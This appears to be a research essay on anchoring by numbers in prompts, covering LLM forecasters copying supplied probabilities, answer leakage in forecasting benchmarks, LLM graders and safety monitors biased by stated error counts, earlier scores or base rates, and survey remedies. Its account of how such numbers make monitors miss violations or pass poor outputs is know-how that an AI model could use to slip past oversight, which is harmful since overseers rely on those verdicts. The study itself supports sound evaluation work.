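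When the number in the prompt is itself a probability, models sometimes copy it. According to ForecastBench's organisers, quoted by Good Judgment (a company that sells human forecasts), GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts included with its questions, and it repeated the forecast exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying the market works well. In Murphy's comparison, repeating the market price scored 81.5 on market questions. Murphy's own system scored significantly higher, at 85.2, but none of the four other AI systems did.

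Supplying an informative number can also make forecasts worse. Murphy gave the base rates to a model that could not search or use other tools, and its score on database questions fell from 59.8 to 51.9. Copying the base rates would have scored 58.3. The model cannot simply have moved every forecast the same fraction of the way toward the base rate, because averaging two sets of forecasts never gives a worse Brier score than the worse of the two. It must have used the base rates less consistently, perhaps relying on them most where they were least appropriate.

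### Questions written after the outcome

ForecastBench takes its database thresholds from figures that exist before the outcome. Other benchmarks test models on past events, and their questions can reveal something about the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of asking whether Queen Elizabeth II, who would have turned 100 in 2026, would live to be 100. If a benchmark scored in 2025 includes the question, a model that knows the scoring date can deduce that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been confirmed yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction.

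They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of scoring. For a threshold question with a deadline, this means waiting for the deadline even when the quantity passes T early. Otherwise, the early "yes" answers enter the dataset while the "no" answers are still pending, and the base rate of "yes" is too high.

Questions that a language model writes from news articles have a different problem, because the news reports what happened more often than what did not, and the details of a question can suggest its answer. On one such dataset, simple classifiers trained by Paleka and colleagues used these shortcuts to predict the yes/no answers with more than 80% accuracy. The dataset was not limited to threshold questions, so this figure does not measure how well the thresholds alone predict the answers.

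A threshold can reveal the size of a quantity without revealing the yes/no answer. In Qin and Andriushchenko's example, the silver deficit was 117.6 million ounces, and a question writer who had read that figure might ask whether the deficit would exceed 115 million. A forecaster who had expected 60 million could learn a great deal from that question. If the writer sets the threshold above the truth as often as below it, the forecaster still has no better than an even chance of answering correctly, but their later estimate will be much more accurate if they move it toward the threshold. If the writer usually rounds down, "yes" will also be right more often than "no".

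Some news-based datasets include slightly altered questions with the opposite answer. This balances the base rate, but Paleka and colleagues consider it only a partial solution because many of the questions remain too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. With thresholds, it can also make the leak worse. If a model is given questions about 115 million and 120 million and predicts that they have opposite answers, it can infer that the deficit was between the two.

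### Checking forecasts against each other

Consistency tests like those of Filbry and colleagues do not require waiting for the outcome. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies the negation test to a threshold. It asks whether more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and whether half or less will be. Another test uses quantities that can move in only one direction. For example, a forecast of how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year should not be lower for a later year.

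Such tests can find an error without showing how to correct it. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model assigns a 40% chance to one election outcome and 50% to another that could happen only if the first did. Setting both to 45% would remove the contradiction, but it would make the first forecast worse if 40% was right. They argue that a model should instead compare the evidence behind the two forecasts.

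Consistent forecasts can also be useless. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) applied 50 kinds of consistency test to 21 models that return probabilities instead of text. On the full set of tests, the models scored between 56.5 and 83.9, while a program that ignored the question and gave every answer the same probability scored 89.4. The models did worst on questions paired with their negations. With one wording of the negation, the two probabilities added up to within 0.05 of 1 in only 7% of cases.

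Consistency seems to be related to accuracy in language models that make forecasts. Feng cites *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* as finding a correlation between forecasters' consistency and their later Brier scores. This may be because careless forecasting harms both.

A forecaster with a consistent pull toward the threshold would pass these tests. With a pull weight of 0.4, the overconfident forecaster described above gives the same probabilities as a forecaster with no pull and a standard deviation of 167. Comparing the answers with one another therefore can't reveal that the first forecaster's standard deviation was 100 before the questions named a threshold.

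## Evaluator prompts that state a number

When one language model grades or checks another's output, its verdict, unlike a forecast, often can't be compared with a later outcome, and the output may never be looked at again. A number in the evaluator prompt could then bias many verdicts without anyone noticing.

| Number in the prompt | What an anchored answer looks like | Harm to oversight |
|---|---|---|
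| Expected count of faults | The reported count moves toward the stated one | Invented faults if the number is too high, missed faults if it is too low |
| Pass mark | Scores move toward the mark | Poor outputs pass a strict mark, and good ones fail a lenient mark |
| Example scores | Scores bunch around the examples | Grades look like human grades without reflecting quality |
| Earlier reviewer's score | The new score moves toward the old one | The second review repeats the first one's mistakes |
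| Base rate of violations | Verdicts follow the base rate more than they should | Missed violations if the prompt calls them rare, false alarms if it calls them common |

### A pass mark is an instruction

If a prompt asks a grader whether an answer deserves more than 7 out of 10, raising the pass mark to 8 should reduce the number of passes without changing how good the grader judges each answer to be. Scores from a prompt that names no pass mark would provide the baseline for testing this.

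In the shift model with a pull weight of 0.4, a strict pass mark would pass 27% of the outputs instead of 16%, and a lenient one would fail 27% instead of 16%. None of the experiments below varies the pass mark, so they cannot show whether graders have this bias. Moon's results suggest that some small models have a different problem, since they barely respond to a stated threshold.

Other numbers in the prompt can change a verdict more easily than the pass mark can. Under the fixed-point model, a pull toward the pass mark never moves a score past it. But suppose the pass mark is 4 out of 5 and the prompt mentions that an earlier reviewer gave a 2. A pull weight of 0.4 toward the 2 lowers a score of 4.5 to 3.5, which turns a pass into a fail.

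### Telling a proofreader how many errors to find

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) tested the effect of stating an expected error count in the prompt. It used ErrorBench, a set of proofreading tasks with 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator had marked three to seven errors in each passage. Six models listed the grammatical errors in each passage and then gave a total.

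Each model saw each passage with five different prompts. One asked whether the text had any errors, and another said that it had some. The other three said that it contained "exactly" a certain number of errors. One gave the annotator's count, one gave two more, and one gave two fewer. The table shows the average number of errors each model reported, minus the annotator's count.

| Model | No number | Two too low | True count | Two too high | Shift from low to high |
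|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −1.7 | 0.0 | +2.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | −1.3 | +0.1 | +2.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 0.0 | +2.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | −1.7 | 0.0 | +1.9 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −2.8 | −3.0 | −2.8 | −2.9 | 0.1 |

The numbers in the low and high prompts differ by four errors, and the average counts from the four GPT and Claude models shifted by 82% to 94% of that difference. When the prompt gave the high number, these models repeated it exactly in at least 93% of their answers, while the Gemini models never did. Telling the models only that the text contained errors changed each model's average count by less than one.

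Telling a model to expect too many errors can still shorten its list. Without a number, GPT-5.4 reported about 12 errors per passage, while the annotator marked about 5 on average. When told to expect two more than the annotator had found, it reported about 7. A stated count can make a model invent errors or drop them, depending on how many it would have reported otherwise.

Two of Yang's examples show both problems. In a passage with four marked errors, GPT-4o found only one, the word "theirselves", when the prompt gave no number. When told to find six, it listed that error again and added five unfounded ones, four of them about nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. In another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors when the prompt gave no number and two when told there were two. The errors it dropped included the misspelling "intesively".

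### A better score without better proofreading

Developers sometimes grade error detection by comparing the model's count with the true one. Yang's version of this measure, Count-F1, is equivalent to

Count-F1 = 2 × min(reported count, true count) / (reported count + true count)

A model that repeats the true count scores 1 even if every error it lists is imaginary, and one that always reports two errors too many scores 0.82 on these passages. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.58 when the prompt gave no number, so giving it a false number improved its score.

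To see whether the proofreading also improved, Yang asked the models to write corrected versions of 83 passages and compared their edits with those of two human annotators. Stating the true count raised Count-F1 by 0.22 on average, but the edit score by only 0.04. The two scores are on different scales, so Yang tested the difference between the two improvements for each model. The difference was statistically significant for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

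Grading the edits still leaves a bad incentive. In a separate analysis of all 123 passages, Yang matched the errors the models described with those the annotator had marked. All six models scored highest when the prompt gave a number that was too low. The score penalises false alarms more heavily than omissions, and a model told to expect few errors may list only the most obvious ones. A developer who chose a prompt by this score would understate the number of errors in the prompt, which is a poor instruction for a safety check.

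Yang uses "anchoring" only to describe the models' behaviour, because the experiment cannot distinguish it from copying or following instructions. The prompt presented the number as a fact and asked the model to find all the errors, so a model that listed six may have been following instructions. The harm to an evaluation is the same whichever explanation is right. The Gemini models' small response is also hard to interpret, because they reported too few errors under every prompt, and the small response may reflect a general tendency to list few errors.

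Yang tested only numbers two above or below the truth, so the results do not show what a number much further off would do. The results also concern counts rather than yes/no verdicts, but a count often decides a verdict. If a developer rejects any text with more than four errors, a text with exactly four should pass, but it will fail if the model copies a 6 from the prompt.

Some evaluations have used similar prompts. Yang mentions a 2024 competition to correct medical notes, where the prompt for the GPT-4 baseline stated that each note had one error or none. One competing system also gave the correcting model another model's guess about where the error was.

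### An earlier reviewer's score

When a model revises a draft until a grader accepts it, the grader's prompt may include the previous draft's score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether this affects the new score. Eight models graded 20 texts of moderate to good quality on a scale from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. One version of the prompt presented the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

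Scores fell in all eight models, though the drop in Llama-3.1-8B could easily be due to chance. The largest drop was 0.71 points, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, followed by 0.41 in GPT-4.1. The share of texts scoring at least 4 fell by 22 percentage points in Claude and 14 in GPT-4.1. These effects are on scores, which the researchers converted into verdicts, ignoring the model's own yes/no answer about whether to accept the text.

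The previous score may not have caused the whole drop. The prompt also called the text a revision, and a grader could reasonably expect less of a text that had already failed. In one test with GPT-4.1, a story scored 5.00 without this information, 4.80 when the prompt only called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also gave an attempt number and a previous score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest that whether there is a previous score may matter more than how high it is. With any previous score from 1.0 to 3.9, GPT-4.1's score for the story almost always began with 4 instead of 5. But an average of 4.36 means the model was using decimals, and looking only at the first digit would miss a change from 4.2 to 4.5.

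Their results for another text look more like a pull toward the previous score. GPT-4.1 scored a summary 4.25 on average without a previous score and 3.82 with one. The previous scores averaged 2.48, so the drop implies a pull weight of 0.24. If the pull is proportional to distance, each extra point in the previous score should raise the new one by 0.24, and the measured increase was 0.27.

They also tested verdicts, using 441 messages that people had sorted into three categories, one of which was prohibited content. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it judged the messages without the earlier label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. Among the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied wrong labels of their own, and accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. An earlier judgment can therefore change a verdict even when that judgment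 is a category rather than a number.

A grader may also follow a number from the party it is judging. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) examined AI referees in war games, where a player proposes an action and claims some chance of success. The correlation between the claimed chance and the difficulty set by Gemini 3.1 Pro was −0.93 under one set of refereeing rules and −0.31 under a looser one. Some correlation is reasonable, because easier actions deserve higher odds, but the difference between the two results shows that the rules also affected how closely the model followed the player's number.

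The number's apparent source may also matter. Lou and Sun found that GPT models were especially consistent in following numbers attributed to an "expert". A prompt that attributes a score to an earlier reviewer may have a similar effect.

### Example scores

Developers often include graded examples to show a model what each score means. This is a legitimate use of numbers, but it can make the model imitate the examples' range. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave a set of essays an average of 66.3, with a standard deviation of 6.1. With only a marking scheme, the AI gave them an average of 53.6, with a standard deviation of 9.8. With five marked essays added, its average rose to 64.0 and the standard deviation fell to 4.3.

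The new marks resemble human marks much more closely, but a grader could achieve this by learning that most essays get about 65, without getting better at telling good essays from bad ones. The change could still affect many pass/fail decisions. If the marks were normally distributed and the pass mark were 50, about 36% of essays would fail without the examples and fewer than 0.1% with them.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores also changed with the order and labels of the levels in the scoring guide.

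### Scores the grader has just given

When a language model gives several scores in one answer, its earlier scores are part of the input for the later ones. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence and then for consistency with the article. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts, so GPT-4's second score added very little information to the first.

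A general impression of each summary could produce the same correlation, even if the first number had no influence on the second. Stureborg and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 give the coherence rating at different places in its answer. The rating's rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.40 when it came first and 0.37 when it came last, so any harm from the preceding scores was small.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a similar pattern across separate items. A model judged reviewers' criticisms of scientific papers, with all the criticisms of each paper in one conversation. For one paper, it called three similar concerns "significant" for nearly identical reasons, while experts consistently considered them only marginally significant.

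Earlier items can also push later scores the other way. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked four models to rate how well passages answered a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Each batch began with passages that human assessors had rated either 0 or 3, followed by passages they had rated 2. The models usually gave the later passages lower scores after passages rated 3 than after passages rated 0, which is the opposite of what anchoring on the first ratings would produce.

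The researchers call this threshold priming, because the first passages seem to set a standard for the rest. The prompt does not state that standard as a number, and later scores move away from it instead of toward it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-13B showed the effect at every batch size. Llama-2-70B showed it with four passages of each kind, but not with four followed by eight. With eight of each, its scores moved slightly in the opposite direction.

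Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, extended the experiment to 49 queries and three models, mainly to test remedies. They measured the size of the difference between batches but not its direction, so their results cannot confirm that the contrast holds generally.

In oversight, a contrast effect means the same output can pass in one batch and fail in another. A mediocre answer would look better after several terrible ones, so a grader might miss more faults in the batches that contain the most.

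### How common are violations?

A prompt may also give the base rate, which is how often the outputs break a rule. A grader should use this rate, because the same suspicious sign is more likely to be a false alarm when violations are rare. But the grader may give it too much or too little weight.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured the effect of a stated number by asking models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The prompt said that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds of "AI" from 1:4 to 4:1, so by Bayes' rule it should multiply a model's odds by 16 for every text.

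Raising the stated base rate from 20% to 80% multiplied the odds by between 1.2 and 4 in six base models, and by between 39 and about 56,000 in five of the six versions trained further as assistants. If a model would consider a text equally likely to come from a person or an AI without knowing the base rate, it should answer 20% to one prompt and 80% to the other, a 16-fold change in the odds. If its odds changed by a factor of 56,000, split evenly between the two prompts, it would answer 0.4% and 99.6%.

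A monitor that behaved like this could miss most violations after reading that they were rare. With a base rate of 20%, evidence that favours a violation by more than 4 to 1 should make a violation the more likely verdict, but this monitor would need about 236 to 1.

The stated rate mainly changed how readily the models answered "AI" and had little consistent effect on how well they told the two kinds of text apart. However, the further-trained models gave more extreme probabilities in general, which accounts for part of the difference. The factor also depended on wording, and for one model it fell from about 42,000 to 270 when the prompt gave the share of human texts first. Laubrock tested open models with at most 12 billion parameters, and many of them did the task badly, so larger monitors may use base rates more sensibly.

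### People who see the machine's answer first

Organisations often have a person check an AI's judgments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who saw an AI's numerical estimate moved their own estimates about halfway toward it on average (a pull weight of 0.51). They did so whether or not the AI's figure was better than their own. The pull seemed stronger under time pressure, although Röseler and colleagues found no such effect in their anchoring experiments.

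Moving halfway toward the AI's estimate is sensible if the two estimates are equally reliable and the aim is a single best estimate. It causes trouble when an organisation treats the expert's figure as a second opinion. If the expert and the AI make independent errors of the same typical size, moving halfway halves the difference between their figures, so they appear to agree more closely. But the average of the two figures becomes less accurate, because it now counts the AI's error three times as heavily as the expert's original error. Its error variance is 25% higher than if the expert had never seen the AI's figure.

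In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports and a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and asked "Is this correct?" People caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors.

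Everyone in the experiment saw a figure, so the missed errors could come from the difficulty of the tables, trust in the AI or a tendency to say yes. The effort of answering "no" also mattered, as people rejected fewer figures when they had to enter the correct value after each rejection. Seeing three wrong figures at the start made no clear difference to how critically people judged the rest.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 participants labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions, and one group did so without seeing GPT-4's suggested labels. In that group, 40% of GPT-4's labels were also chosen by a majority of the people labelling the same quotation. When people saw GPT-4's labels first, this rose to between 81% and 87%.

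The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the majority labels. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrong labels, was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against those from people who had seen its suggestions. Some of the extra agreement may be justified, since its suggestions could have included themes that people had overlooked. But GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the higher score does not mean that it had improved at the task.

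## Question formats that reduce or reveal the effect

Asking for an estimate without mentioning the threshold prevents all three of the threshold's effects. Someone who wants to know whether a river is longer than 500 km can ask for its length and make the comparison afterwards. Likewise, a developer can leave the pass mark out of an evaluator prompt, ask the grading model for a score and use a program to check whether the score is high enough. The estimate can still be inaccurate. With no number in the prompt, GPT-5.4 reported more than twice as many errors in the ErrorBench passages as the annotator had marked.

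The other formats each deal with part of the problem.

| Format | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate first, then the threshold | The threshold's effect on the estimate | Errors in the estimate, which may carry over to the yes/no answer | Some people cannot give a figure |
| Thresholds chosen at random | Dependence on a single number | The pull of each threshold | A larger sample |
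| "Less than T or more than T?" | Yes-saying | Shifts, comparison errors and guessing | Almost none |
| Several thresholds at once | Many contradictions between answers | A possible pull toward the middle of the list | A longer question |
| Quantiles | Any stated value of the quantity | Ranges that are too narrow | A harder task |
| A whole distribution | Part of the pull on the average | A smaller pull, and a narrower spread | Training for respondents |

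### Asking for an estimate first

If people estimate a quantity before they see a threshold, the threshold cannot have affected the estimate. Estimating first may also reduce the threshold's effect on the yes/no answer, because people tend to answer consistently with a figure they have just given. In Hurd's experiment, the first threshold had no consistent effect on homeowners who had already valued their house. But they also knew more about the household's finances, so the order of the questions may not have been the reason.

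People's own estimates may then act as anchors. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people give ranges that are too narrow because they start from a best guess and adjust too little. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, tested this by asking for ranges with a 50% or 90% chance of containing the true value of unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore. Some people first wrote down a best guess, some only kept one in mind, and some received another participant's guess.

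| Before giving the range | 50% ranges containing the truth (%) | 90% ranges containing the truth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No guess requested or supplied | 35 | 34–35 |
| Own guess, kept in mind | Not tested | 35 |
| Own guess, written down | 42–47 | 40–45 |
| Another person's guess | 27–33 | 31–35 |

Writing down a guess made people less overconfident, the opposite of what Tversky and Kahneman's account implies. Writing the guess may have made them notice how little they knew. On a ten-point scale, people rated their ability to estimate the quantity at 3.5 after writing their own guess and 5.1 after reading someone else's.

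Seeing another person's guess pulled people's estimates toward it. On a logarithmic scale, the guesses people saw correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5 with the middle of the range they gave, compared with almost zero for guesses they had not seen. But seeing a guess did not make people significantly more overconfident than having no guess, so an anchor can move a range without reliably making it narrower.

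Telling people not to be overconfident also raised the share of their 50% ranges that contained the truth, from 29% to 38%. In a preliminary experiment, just describing the problem had not helped. None of these experiments used a threshold question, so they do not show whether a written guess or a warning would improve a yes/no answer.

### Random thresholds and balanced wording

Researchers can measure how strongly a threshold pulls later estimates by randomly giving each respondent one of several thresholds. Suppose the average estimate is 360 after a threshold of 300 and 440 after a threshold of 500. The average rises by 80 when the threshold rises by 200, so the pull weight is 80/200 = 0.4. If the pull weight is constant, the average without a threshold would be 400, since 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 300 = 360.

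The same method does not work for yes/no answers because, at every threshold, a shift looks the same as a wider spread of beliefs. Telling the two apart requires a group that sees no threshold.

Researchers can also tell respondents that the number is random, so it no longer looks like a hint. *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of studies on prices that found smaller effects when the numbers were explicitly random. But numbers rolled on loaded dice influenced legal professionals' judgments, which is a reason not to rely on this method alone.

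Balanced wording takes less effort. Nobody can answer "yes" to "Is it less than T or more than T?", and in Hurd's experiment this wording reduced the number of high answers. Other biases remain. The Bielefeld students who chose between "before" and "after" still gave too many extreme answers, and Tam's students preferred "greater" even at median thresholds. Alternating the order of "less" and "more" cancels a preference for whichever comes first, but not a preference for the word "more".

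### Several thresholds at once

A question can also present 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 together and ask for the probability that the quantity exceeds each one. Respondents can then see that the probability of exceeding 600 should not be higher than that of exceeding 500. Language models also gave more consistent answers in Filbry and colleagues' tests when given related questions together. The New York Federal Reserve's monthly consumer survey uses a similar format, asking for the probability that inflation will fall in each of several intervals.

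The list can still act as an anchor. Suppose beliefs have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 100, and a list from 400 to 800 pulls the mean 40% of the way to its middle, 600. The mean moves to 480, and the probability given for "more than 500" rises from 16% to 42%. The same pull toward a single threshold of 500 would have raised it only to 27%, while a list centred on 400 would have left the mean unchanged. A list can therefore bias the answer more or less than a single threshold, depending on where it is centred.

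The way the list divides the range also matters. Holm and colleagues cite evidence that people assign an event a higher total probability when a question splits it into parts. Replacing "above 500" with "500 to 600" and "above 600" could therefore raise the total probability people assign to values above 500, even without anchoring.

### Quantiles instead of probabilities

In a quantile question, the researcher names a probability and the respondent supplies the value, for instance the length that they think the river has a 10% chance of exceeding. The question contains no length that could act as an anchor, but people usually give values that are not extreme enough.

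Block and Harper recalculated the results of Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 comparison of the two formats. People who supplied values in effect gave 80% ranges, which contained the truth only 52% of the time. People who judged the odds of those values in effect gave 32% ranges, which contained the truth 48% of the time.

*Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson, 1999) likewise found much more overconfidence when people produced ranges than when they judged the probability of stated claims. Juslin and colleagues later proposed that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative. If someone remembers four river lengths and gives the shortest and longest as a range, a fifth river from the same population will fall inside it only 60% of the time. But the share of the four that exceed 500 km will, on average, match the share in the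 population. The same memories therefore produce ranges that are too narrow and probabilities that are about right.

This explanation doesn't depend on anchoring, but anchoring could produce a similar difference. In the 1974 experiment, a pull weight of 0.47 would raise a probability of 10% to 25%, which matches the second group's median odds of 3 to 1. Those events happened about a quarter of the time, so the pull would have almost exactly offset the overconfidence.

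### Drawing a whole distribution

Holm and colleagues tested whether people are less affected by a threshold when they describe a whole distribution. They asked 732 Americans about the price of a night in a four-star hotel in central Rome. Most first judged whether the average price was lower or higher than $134 or $546. They then either estimated the average or drew a histogram of the prices, with 16 bars covering $0 to $799. A control group drew the histogram without seeing a threshold.

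The average direct estimate was $292 after the low threshold and $481 after the high one, a difference of $189. The averages calculated from the histograms were $339 and $418, a difference of about $80. The anchoring index was 0.53 for the direct estimates and 0.16 for the histograms. Drawing a histogram also brought people's averages about $35 closer to the true average of $279.50.

Some of the effect returned when people drew the histogram first and then gave a single number for the average. Their estimates differed by about $145 between the two thresholds. The histogram format may therefore have hidden part of the threshold's influence instead of removing it.

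The thresholds also narrowed the histograms. The average standard deviation was $151 in the control group, $141 after the low threshold and $134 after the high one. The fixed-point, Bayesian and shift models predict different spreads for the same movement in the mean, so we can roughly compare their predictions with these figures. The predictions below use Holm and colleagues' averages, including the control group's mean of $363.

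| Threshold | Pull weight | Spread predicted: fixed-point | Spread predicted: Bayesian | Spread predicted: shift | Observed spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $134 | 0.10 | $135 | $143 | $151 | $141 |
| $546 | 0.30 | $106 | $126 | $151 | $134 |

The Bayesian model comes closest for both thresholds. If prices are normally distributed, the averages for the high threshold imply that the share of prices above $546 rose from about 11% to 17%. The fixed-point model predicts no change. But the histograms describe how prices differ between hotels, not how unsure people were about the average price, so they are only indirect evidence about the models.

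The method takes more effort than a simple question. Participants had to learn what a histogram is, pass a comprehension test and practise with the drawing tool. Their median score on the practice task was 99 out of 100, but a short survey may not have room for the training.

### Two ways to ask AI researchers about dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) shows how much answers can depend on which number the question supplies. It reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers were randomly assigned to one of two formats. In the fixed-years format, they gave the probability of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years (the horizons listed in the 2024 preprint). In the fixed-probabilities format, they gave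 the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

The combined answers reached a 50% chance after 34 years in the fixed-years format and after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format. The fixed-years format also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 2023 survey is the latest in the series for which a search found published results, though Grace wrote in July 2025, in a reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that results from a 2024 survey would be out soon. The 2023 forecasts are old. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The difference between the formats is still informative, because respondents were randomly assigned to a format, which rules out a difference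 in who answered.

Anchoring on each year separately does not easily explain it. If the chance of success is the same every year, a 50% chance within 17 years means a 75% chance within 34. In the shift model, a question about 34 years could lower that 75% toward 50%, but it would reach 50% only if the estimate moved all the way to 34 years.

The three years could instead work together as an anchor. Their average is about 23, so a pull toward it could not move the 50% point from 17 years to 34. A pull toward 40 alone could, but its weight would have to be 0.74, larger than most values found for people's estimates. This calculation treats 17 years as the unprompted answer, but the fixed-probabilities format may itself bias answers toward early dates.

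Other explanations are possible. Researchers may hesitate to give a high probability to something so dramatic, whatever the year. Those who think it may never happen can give a low probability for every year, but have no natural answer when asked for the year when the probability reaches 90%. Grace and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which may contribute too.

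Wording alone can have a larger effect. The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2047 when the question was about automating all tasks and 2116 when it was about automating all occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. To test for anchoring, a survey could ask some researchers about 5, 10 and 20 years from now and others about 20, 40 and 80. If the years act as anchors, the second group should forecast later dates.

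### Remedies for language models

Jhang tested whether asking a model for several estimates reduces anchoring. The models gave five estimates of a quantity, each with a weight, and Jhang averaged them. With random numbers in the prompt, the anchoring index for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but the index for gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.04 to 0.20. These two comparisons are descriptive. A planned test on Claude Sonnet 5.5 found no significant change.

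The results may be opposite because Qwen3-8B was nearly copying the number in the prompt, so any other estimates in its list would reduce that number's influence. When a model already recalls the right answer, four more estimates can't improve it, and some of them may be closer to the number in the prompt.

Jhang later used probability problems without thresholds to separate the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. The average error across four models was 5.1 percentage points for a single answer, 7.8 for several unweighted estimates and 10.5 for weighted ones. Averaging the weighted estimates without their weights changed the error by only 0.05 points, so the extra error came from asking for weights. Asking the models to work through the arithmetic reduced the error to 0.8 points.

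Changing the answer scale can reduce how often models copy figures from a problem without making their estimates more accurate. Jhang found that when a problem stated its figures as percentages and models answered on a scale from 0 to 100, they gave one of those figures as their estimate 31% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 13, they did so only 1% of the time, but their average error rose by 6.8 points.

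Telling a model to ignore a number is also unreliable. Jhang reports that Lou and Sun found such instructions did not remove anchoring in stronger GPT models. Instructions can also make a model overcorrect. Jhang told models how a story had ended, then asked them to disregard the ending and judge how likely it had been. GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a Gemini model gave lower probabilities on average than when they had not been told the ending. Asking in a separate conversation avoids the problem because the model never receives the information.

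A model can answer the same question many times, which makes it easy to average its answers over high and low thresholds, but the average depends on where the thresholds are. Jhang placed them at the same ratio above and below the true value, so a model that copied both would have a geometric average exactly equal to the truth without using any knowledge of the answer. To recover the model's own estimate, the thresholds would have to be centred on the estimates it gives without a threshold, and a researcher who already has those doesn't need the average.

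### A procedure for yes/no threshold questions

Someone who has to use a yes/no threshold question can measure its bias by leaving the threshold out for part of the sample. The following design is reasonable for 1,200 respondents.

1. Run a small pilot with the open question. Choose thresholds near the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of the estimates, and a fourth beyond almost all of them. If a decision depends on a particular value, use it in place of the nearest of the first three.
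2. In the main survey, ask 400 people, chosen at random, the open question only. They provide the baseline, so the pilot's percentiles need not be exact.
3. Give each of the other 800 people one threshold at random, 200 for each threshold. If they answer questions about several quantities, mix high and low thresholds, because Tam's students were influenced by the thresholds in other questions.
4. Ask half of each group "Is it more than T?" and the other half "Is it less than T?" If measuring yes-saying is not a goal, use balanced wording and alternate the order of the options.
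5. Put any request for an estimate after the threshold question, and do not count those estimates as unprompted.

For a language model, the same design needs a new conversation for every answer, as in the diagnostic test described earlier.

Suppose 16% of the open-question group gives an estimate above 500. Of 100 people asked whether the quantity is more than 500, 33 say "yes". Of another 100 asked whether it is less than 500, 20 say "no". The 13-point difference between the wordings estimates the probability of yes-saying. Dividing 20% by 0.87 gives 23% as the share above the threshold without yes-saying, which is still 7 points higher than in the open-question group. A shift with a pull weight of about 0.26 would produce this gap, but so could comparison errors or guessing. Answers at the most distant threshold help to identify guessing.

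The standard errors of these estimates are about 6 points for yes-saying and 4 for the remaining surplus, so asking about a single quantity would not establish that the surplus is real. If the probability of yes-saying is the same at all four thresholds, estimating it from all of them together would roughly halve its standard error. Repeating the survey with ten quantities would reduce the standard error of the average surplus to between 1 and 2 points, if the errors are independent.

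The researcher should publish the shares from the open question and from each wording (here 16%, 33% and 20%), the number of people who answered each, the exact questions and how the thresholds were chosen. The 16% is the best single figure if people can answer the open question well. If many cannot, as with household spending, the researcher should report the range and explain why the formats may give different results. The correction applies only to the group, because the researcher cannot tell which people would have answered differently without the threshold.
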